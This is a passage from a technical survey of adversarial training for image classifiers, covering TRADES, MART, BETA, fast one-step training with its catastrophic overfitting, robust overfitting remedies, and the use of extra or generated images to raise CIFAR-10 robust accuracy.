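The plain PGD loss is the cross-entropy on the attacked image alone, so the trainer can trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy only by changing the radius. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) designed the TRADES loss to provide another way to control this trade-off.

They split the robust error, the share of images on which some perturbation in S causes a mistake, into two parts:

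$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of unmodified images that the model misclassifies. The boundary error R_bdy is the share that it classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary. For the wide CIFAR-10 network of Madry et al., the natural error is 12.7% and the robust error under 20-step PGD is 54.2%, so the boundary error is the difference, 41.5%.

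Accuracy on unmodified inputs can conflict with robustness to attack. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, inputs lie evenly on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on unmodified inputs, but an attacker can always move an input into a neighbouring strip, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% with or without an attacker. Which classifier is better depends on how much the trainer cares about attacks.

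TRADES gives each part its own term. For several classes, with p(x) for the model's probabilities on x, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the perturbed prediction departs from the clean one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

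The divergence is zero when the predictions on the original and perturbed images agree, whether or not they are right. Raising β makes predictions more stable but lowers clean accuracy. PGD now maximizes the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. It has to start from a point slightly away from the original image, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero.

With TRADES, Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where earlier defences had reached at most 47%, and won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions. TRADES remains a standard baseline, and the leading CIFAR-10 methods of Wang and colleagues in 2023 and Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024 both used it for training.

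However, TRADES has a weakness at low β. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed between runs. Two of the runs with β = 3 ended as follows:

| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
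| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable run has higher accuracy on unmodified images and under PGD, so a trainer who selects models by PGD accuracy would choose it. But Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers its accuracy far more than PGD does. This reveals gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer help the attacker find them. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the second term, which compares two outputs of the same model rather than an output and a label. The model can lower that term by making the divergence hard to increase by gradient ascent.

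At a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, this happened in all ten runs with β = 1, in seven of ten with β = 3, and in none with β = 6. Larger batches and lower learning rates also helped. Some runs recovered without intervention. Li and colleagues propose adding random noise to the inputs whenever a measure of the attack's convergence indicates a problem. A precaution that takes less compute is to run Square Attack on a few hundred validation images before choosing a model.

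### MART

An image that the model misclassifies unmodified is already lost, since the attacker can simply leave it alone. For such an image, the second term of TRADES asks the model to keep its wrong answer steady. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) points out that misclassified images can undermine methods that align clean and perturbed predictions. MART, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, treats these images differently. It generates x′ with the usual cross-entropy attack and minimises

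$$-\log p_y(x')-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The first two terms raise the probability of the correct class on the attacked image and lower that of the most probable wrong class. The last term resembles the one in TRADES, but the factor 1 − p_y(x) gives it more weight when the model is unsure or wrong about the unmodified image.

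Two made-up images in a two-class problem show the difference. The attack reduces the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6 on image A and from 0.3 to 0.2 on image B. Both β and λ are 5.

| Loss | Image A | Image B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 0.51 | 1.61 | 3.2 |
| TRADES | 1.24 | 1.34 | 1.1 |
| MART | 1.13 | 3.32 | 2.9 |

TRADES penalises the correct but unstable prediction on A almost as heavily as the wrong prediction on B. MART puts most of the penalty on B, mainly because its first two terms penalise failure to predict the correct label under attack.

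### Different objectives for attacker and defender

All three methods replace the error rate, which is the real target, with a smooth loss that can be optimized using gradients. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is never smaller than the classification error, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The defender can therefore reduce the error by minimizing this upper bound, but an attacker who raises the bound may leave the error at 0.

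Suppose an attacker can produce either of two outputs on a four-class problem, where the first class is correct.

| Output probabilities | Cross-entropy | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.35 | No |
| (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) | 0.71 | Yes |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example by choosing a perturbation that gives a higher loss but leaves the classification correct. More classes make the problem worse because, with enough of them, spreading the probability across all classes can make the loss arbitrarily high while the correct class stays narrowly ahead.

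Robey and colleagues give the attacker the margin instead. With z again for the model's scores, the margin of a wrong class j is z_j − z_y, which is positive when j beats the correct class. The defender keeps the cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)]\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\neq y}\ \big(z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big).$$

The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker maximises the margin, which is not the loss the defender minimises. Robey and colleagues prove that the perturbation in S with the largest margin causes a mistake whenever any perturbation in S can. The proof assumes that the margin is maximised exactly, which on a deep network is as hard as maximising the cross-entropy exactly. Madry and colleagues had already tried the margin's largest value over the wrong classes, known as the Carlini–Wagner loss.

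### BETA and its results

What the new algorithm, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), adds is a separate search for each wrong class:

1. Keep one perturbation for every wrong class.
2. For each class j, take a gradient step that raises z_j − z_y, then project the perturbation back to the ball. Repeat this a set number of times.
3. Return the perturbation with the largest margin.

BETA adversarial training then updates the weights to reduce the cross-entropy at that perturbation. With ten classes, it needs nine searches per image, one for each incorrect class. At ten steps per search, that takes 90 forward and backward passes, compared with ten for PGD. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it would need 999 searches per image.

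When used to test finished models, thirty steps of BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. But a targeted attack that AutoAttack already includes did as well or slightly better with the same number of steps, so the gain probably comes from targeting each class rather than from anything specific to BETA.

Robey and colleagues compared the training losses on a ResNet-18 network, using CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They tested each model under five attacks, at its best checkpoint and at the end of training. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks.

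| Training method (attack steps) | Clean, best checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD (10) | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES (10) | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART (10) | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA (10) | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA (20) | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, the four ten-step methods have accuracies under attack within 1.5 points of one another. TRADES does not show the advantage it had in 2019, though the networks and attacks differ. MART is about a point more accurate than plain PGD under attack but five points less accurate on clean inputs. Ten-step BETA has the highest clean accuracy of the five models in the table, but it uses nine times as much attack computation as the other ten-step methods.

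BETA's advantage is clearest at the end of training. The other three methods lose between 2 and 4 points after their best checkpoint, a decline known as robust overfitting, while BETA loses almost nothing. Robey and colleagues conclude that the decline comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective. Results from one small network on one dataset are weak evidence for such a general claim, and saving the best checkpoint avoids most of the decline with far less computation.

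## Two ways training fails, and how to prevent them

Training with a one-step attack saves computation but risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model loses almost all its robustness within a single epoch (one pass through the training set). Multi-step training usually avoids this at the standard radii but often leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while falling on new images over many epochs.

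### Making the attack cheaper

Most of the computation in PGD training goes into the attack. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that seven-step training of a wide CIFAR-10 network takes about four days on one graphics processor (GPU). Two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs, respectively, to train robust ImageNet networks.

Their "free" method relies on the fact that one backward pass can produce the gradients for the weights and the pixels together, whereas PGD training computes them in separate passes. It works as follows:

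1. Run one forward and backward pass on the current batch with its current perturbations, and compute both gradients.
2. Update the weights. Then move each pixel's perturbation by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip it to the ball.
3. Do this m times on the same batch, then carry the perturbations over to the next batch as a starting point.

Training runs for 1/m of the usual number of epochs, so the total number of passes matches ordinary training. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under a twenty-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

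| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.4% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the free method worked mainly because each attack started from a nonzero perturbation. They therefore returned to FGSM, which researchers had dismissed as too weak for training, and gave it a random start. The attack draws a random perturbation from the ball, takes one sign step of size α and clips the result. Each weight update takes two passes.

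| Training attack (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start, α = 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues' claim that FGSM training is as effective as PGD training holds against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD. But PGD training also improved with the same modern training schedule, and it ended 4.6 points ahead of the best FGSM run.

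Most of FGSM training's speed-up over the original PGD code came from a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls to zero. FGSM training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes, while the original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. With the same changes, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so switching from PGD to FGSM accounts for a factor of about 2.8. On ImageNet at 2/255, FGSM training took 12 hours and reached 43.4%, while free training took 52 hours and reached 43.3%.

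### The collapse

Two of the FGSM runs in the table ended with no robustness, although their clean accuracy was as good as the others'. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The model overfits to the FGSM attack rather than to the training images, so its accuracy under PGD drops to zero even on those images.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Until about epoch 23, FGSM was a good substitute for PGD, with the average loss under PGD at most 5% higher than under FGSM. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who monitored only the training attack would have thought the model had suddenly improved. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse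 with a different one-step attack, so the problem is not specific to FGSM.

### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point x + η in the ball around it:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big).$$

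The average of this cosine is the gradient alignment. It equals 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

FGSM can miss the worst input when the loss bends. In the earlier model with one input and one ReLU, FGSM moves to −0.4, where the logistic loss is 0.37, but the worst input is 0.4, where the loss is 0.85. Training on −0.4 gives no information about the loss at 0.4. A network can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by bending the loss so that FGSM moves in the wrong direction.

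Such a bend can arise even in a very small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so a small random change to the input switched many ReLUs on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

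### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, so the model never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running PGD training with every perturbation pushed to a corner of the ball, where all pixels move by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety doesn't seem to matter much.

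Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2-\tfrac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}.$$

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about 7.1/255. For α = 16/255 it is the full 8/255, the same as for plain FGSM. These are the two settings that collapsed. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and early stopping reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

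Shorter perturbations raise the radius at which training collapses but do not prevent the collapse. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest radius at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger radii. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

### GradAlign and later remedies

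The simplest remedy is to stop training when the failure begins. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped when accuracy against the attack suddenly dropped. With this check, plain FGSM reached 38.9% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended early.

GradAlign, the method of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, tries to keep the loss nearly linear. It adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss, with a weight λ that the trainer chooses:

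$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big).$$

With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a radius of 32/255, or over 200 epochs at the standard radius. But the trainer has to differentiate an expression that already contains gradients, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and used up much of the time FGSM saves.

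Researchers have since proposed many remedies that need less computation. Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods in *FastAT Benchmark*, using the same networks, training schedule and data, and ran each method three times. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 |
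| GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 |
| LIET | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 49 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 |

LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the model's outputs on nearby inputs. Both came within half a point of multi-step training in less than half the time. However, success on one dataset does not reliably carry over to another. On CIFAR-100, NuAT reached 14.4%, less than plain FGSM, while LIET reached 26.6% and multi-step training 26.9%.

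Researchers still don't agree on why the loss bends. *ZeroGrad* (2021) attributes this to pixels with tiny gradients, because FGSM moves them by the full step even though the gradient's sign is easily reversed. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) examines the training data instead and shows that certain image features can cause the collapse. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the FGSM pattern to a weak backdoor trigger, since the collapsed model predicts the class from the perturbation. They propose fine-tuning the model to repair it, or penalising unusually large weights to prevent the problem.

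### Weight drift

Another explanation looks at the weights instead of the attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches. One was the current set w. The other was a moving average, updated after each batch by

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w,$$

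which mostly reflects the last five epochs or so. Within one interval of 100 batches, the accuracy of the current weights under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% throughout.

Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. After the collapse, moving along this path removed 69–77% of the PGD accuracy, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level. If the loss is that flat along the path, gradient descent barely pushes the weights back once they have drifted.

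This complements the explanation based on linearity, because the drift ends in the same nonlinear loss. But the flatness is surprising, because FGSM accuracy doubled in the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed. Softened labels may partly explain this. Pan's training setup uses a target for the correct class well below the usual 100%, which keeps the loss above 1.4 even for an ideal prediction and makes the differences smaller. The experiment also doesn't identify what starts the drift.

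Pan's remedy is a guard that checks accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the guard replaces the weights with their moving average. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points, while every observed collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points.

The guard is added to a one-step method that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. Without the guard, two of four CIFAR-10 runs succeeded, averaging 50.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other two ended at about 7.5%. With it, all four runs succeeded and averaged 50.45%. Multi-step PGD with weight averaging scored slightly higher, at 50.49%, but the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. By Pan's own timings, the guarded method takes 1.05 hours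 and multi-step training takes about two.

Four runs are too few to show that the guard is reliable. As Pan notes, zero collapses in four would be consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Three of the four runs finished without a reset, so the guard made a difference in only one. The best evidence comes from repeating that run with a threshold of 10 points. The guard then reacted one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

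The guard also depends on the moving average staying robust. With plain FGSM training, the average eventually loses robustness too, and the guarded run reached only 38.3%.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training can fail by overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks with PGD until the training loss levelled off and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout. Robust accuracy peaked soon after the first scheduled drop in the learning rate and then declined, while the training loss on attacked images kept falling. In ordinary deep learning, long training usually does no harm.

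| Dataset | Perturbation set | Best robust accuracy | At end of training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The decline affected earlier comparisons between methods. TRADES had seemed to beat plain PGD training by about ten points. Using the same network and the same twenty-step attack, Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES. When they trained TRADES to the end, it fell to 49.4%. Most of its apparent advantage had come from stopping early, and Rice and colleagues conclude that the same is true of nearly all earlier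 improvements on PGD training.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its test accuracy makes the result look better than it is. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on those. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run. A small validation set is therefore enough, and the only extra computation is a PGD attack on it after each epoch.

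### Other remedies for robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues also tried the standard remedies for overfitting on the same network, tuning each one separately.

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | At end of training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (blanking out a patch of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
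| 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier | 59.8% | 52.9% |

None of these gave a better final model than early stopping. Only the extra images clearly raised peak robust accuracy, and even then the trainer had to pick a good checkpoint because robust accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch. Larger networks had higher peaks but declined in the same way, and smoother learning-rate schedules lowered the peak without preventing the decline.

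Weight averaging keeps the same kind of moving average as Pan's guard, but uses the averaged weights as the final model. It adds almost no training time. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, multi-step PGD training scored 44.3% under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.5% with it, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.4%. Averaging may not account for the whole difference. Pan and Yao also write that they applied averaging and softened labels to every method, which is hard to reconcile with a separate entry for PGD without averaging.

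*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) adds a second adversary, which changes the weights instead of the image. With V for a small set of weight changes, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v\in V}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The trainer attacks the images, moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that the benefit comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting. If the allowed weight change V is too large, robustness falls, apparently because the network has to use capacity to withstand changes to its own weights.

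### Competing explanations

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that empirical studies point mainly to two causes. One is that the model memorises training images whose attacked versions it cannot classify by any general rule. The other is that training settles in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. The paper notes that early stopping and weight averaging only partly solve the problem.

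Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that the model abandons features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to separate cars and trucks from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. Early in training, the benefit of shared features outweighs this drawback. Once the loss is low, the model can reduce it further by relying on features that belong to only one class, such as the shape of a car's roof, and it becomes easier to fool.

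To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how similar the features behind the model's decisions were across classes. In a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run, the similarity rose until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108, then fell. When the model learned from another network's probabilities instead of from labels that give one class 100%, the similarity hardly fell and robust overfitting was milder. These probabilities, called soft labels, preserve the information that a car resembles a truck. The evidence is largely correlational, though, and the loss of shared features could be a by-product of memorisation.

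*Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further explanations, based on how much data robust learning needs, how stable the training procedure is and how complex a robust classifier has to be. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker has the wrong objective. Because each explanation comes with a remedy that reduces the decline, a remedy's success is only weak evidence for one explanation over the others. Several causes may well operate together.

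Robust overfitting is a separate problem from catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented the sudden collapse but that training for more than 30 epochs still slightly lowered robustness on the test set.

### Diagnosing a training run

The two failures are easy to tell apart by running PGD on training images. After catastrophic overfitting, the model fails on attacked training images as well as test images, whereas in robust overfitting its accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving. The attack needs enough steps to reveal catastrophic overfitting. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was already defeating the model.

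Validation accuracy can also be misleading. In one of Pan's unguarded runs, accuracy stayed at 59% on the validation images under ten-step PGD, but on the test set it fell to 26% under fifty-step PGD and below 8% under AutoAttack. The only visible sign of failure was a clean accuracy of 93%, compared with about 80% in healthy runs.

| Sign in the training log | Likely cause | Test that confirms it | Remedy |
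|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the one-step training attack jumps within an epoch, often with a rise in clean accuracy | Catastrophic overfitting | Ten-step PGD on a batch of training images gives accuracy near zero | Go back to a checkpoint from before the jump, then use a shorter step, GradAlign or a multi-step attack |
| Validation accuracy under PGD drops by 8 points or more in one epoch of one-step training | The start of catastrophic overfitting | The one-step and PGD perturbations no longer point in similar directions | Reset to the averaged weights if they are still robust |
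| Robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but slowly falls on validation images | Robust overfitting | The same PGD attack on both sets shows a widening gap | Keep the best validation checkpoint, and add weight averaging, weight perturbation or more data |
| Clean accuracy is far above that of similar runs, while validation accuracy under PGD looks normal | A collapse that the validation check missed | AutoAttack on images not used for training or validation gives much lower accuracy | Discard the run and retrain with a multi-step attack |

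## Adding data, model size and compute

Early stopping and weight averaging reduce robust overfitting, but models still do much better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set even under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. They suspected that the set's 50,000 images are enough for ordinary accuracy but too few for robustness. Larger training sets have since produced much of the progress in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

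### Why robustness needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that such a gap exists in a simple model of the data. There are two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example is a list of d numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g.$$

Here θ is a fixed pattern of length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, and g is independent Gaussian noise in every entry. The noise level σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). The attacker can move every entry by up to ε, which is at most 1/4 and stays the same as d grows. Under these assumptions:

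- One labelled example is usually enough for a classifier with at most 1% error on unmodified inputs.
- A constant times ε²√d examples are usually enough for at most 1% error under attack.
- If σ is at the top of its range and θ is itself random, no learning method does noticeably better than guessing under attack with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples. More computing power does not help.

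A numerical example shows where the square root comes from. Let d be 10,000, σ be 5 and ε be 0.25, and let every entry of θ be +1 or −1. The linear classifier's weights are the average of y·x over the training examples. An unmodified input of class +1 then scores about 10,000 on average. As in the earlier linear example, the attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

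| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Attacker lowers the score by | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 10,200 | 0.006% | 53% |
| 2 | 2.93 | 7,300 | under 0.001% | 8% |
| 4 | 2.15 | 5,400 | under 0.001% | 0.04% |

With one example, each weight consists mostly of noise. Its effects largely cancel on an unmodified input, but they add up under attack.

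Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n. If d rises to 160,000 and σ to 10, four examples leave as much noise in each weight as one did before, and the attack again succeeds more than half the time. So sixteen times as many inputs require four times as many examples.

The theorem can't be used to calculate a figure for CIFAR-10, because its constants are unspecified and it assumes data drawn from two Gaussian distributions, which photographs are not. The gap also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model, inspired by MNIST, in which every input is +1 or −1. Rounding then undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough even under attack. In their experiments, a fixed rounding-like layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000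 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Images without labels

Labelling hundreds of thousands of new images is expensive, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argued that most of the extra images need no human labels. Robustness requires the model's answer to stay stable around each image, and an ordinary classifier is already accurate enough to supply that answer. Their method has three steps:

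1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

They proved that, in the Gaussian model, this method needs only about as many labels as ordinary accuracy requires, and the remaining examples can be unlabelled. They also tested it on SVHN by removing the labels from 531,000 images. At a radius of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without these images, 86.0% with the classifier's labels and 86.4% with the true labels, so nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves.

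Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to select 500,000 images resembling CIFAR-10's ten classes from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Training on these images with TRADES gave 62.5% accuracy under the group's strongest PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model. Using only a fifth of the new images gave about half of the gain.

Larger networks improved the result further. The best model in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reached 65.87% with extra images and 57.14% without them. Selecting more images from the collection also brings in more that belong to none of the ten classes, which limits how much it can supply. The collection's curators later withdrew it because it contained offensive images.

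### Generated images

In 2021, two DeepMind teams with some members in common replaced the outside images with synthetic ones. Their best results used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing it step by step. They trained the model only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, combined generated images with weight averaging and CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another. Robust accuracy was 60.07% with CutMix and averaging, 63.58% with generated images, and 64.20% with all three. Rice and colleagues had found that similar image-mixing methods gave no better final model than early stopping. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that averaging helps most when robust accuracy does not decline during training, and that both CutMix and extra data prevent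 that decline.

It may seem odd that a generator trained on the same 50,000 images can add anything. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, point out that its samples are more varied than cropped or blended copies of the originals. Adversarial training can then enforce stable answers in parts of the image space that the training set does not cover. For a large enough network, they give three conditions that make this work:

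- The classifier that labels the samples is accurate on realistic images.
- The generator doesn't produce images that fool this classifier.
- The generator has some chance of producing any realistic image.

The samples can improve robust accuracy even if they don't look good. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and drew extremely blurry images from it. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points when these images made up a fifth of the training data.

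Higher-quality generated images improve robustness further. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model and judged image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. A mid-sized network trained with one million of the new images reached 63.35% robust accuracy, almost matching the 63.38% that Gowal and colleagues had obtained with 100 million older ones. Image quality may not explain all of the improvement, because the new generator produced images of a requested class and so supplied their labels directly.

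### The record since 2017

Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record again in 2024 by using a larger network and several times as many generated images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) improved that network without retraining it. The method computes the mean and standard deviation of each internal feature over the training set, then replaces the feature with its mean whenever the two are close and leaves larger deviations unchanged. Small deviations carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. The replacement has a zero gradient, so part of the improvement could come from gradient masking.

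The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the figures except the second come from AutoAttack or a slightly extended version of it.

| Work | Extra training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | None | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 pictures | 62.5% (PGD) |
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* | Pictures from the same collection | 65.87% |
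| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million generated | 64.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues | Same network, modified after training | 75.28% |

On ImageNet at 4/255, MeanSparse raised the best RobustBench score from 59.56% to 62.12%.

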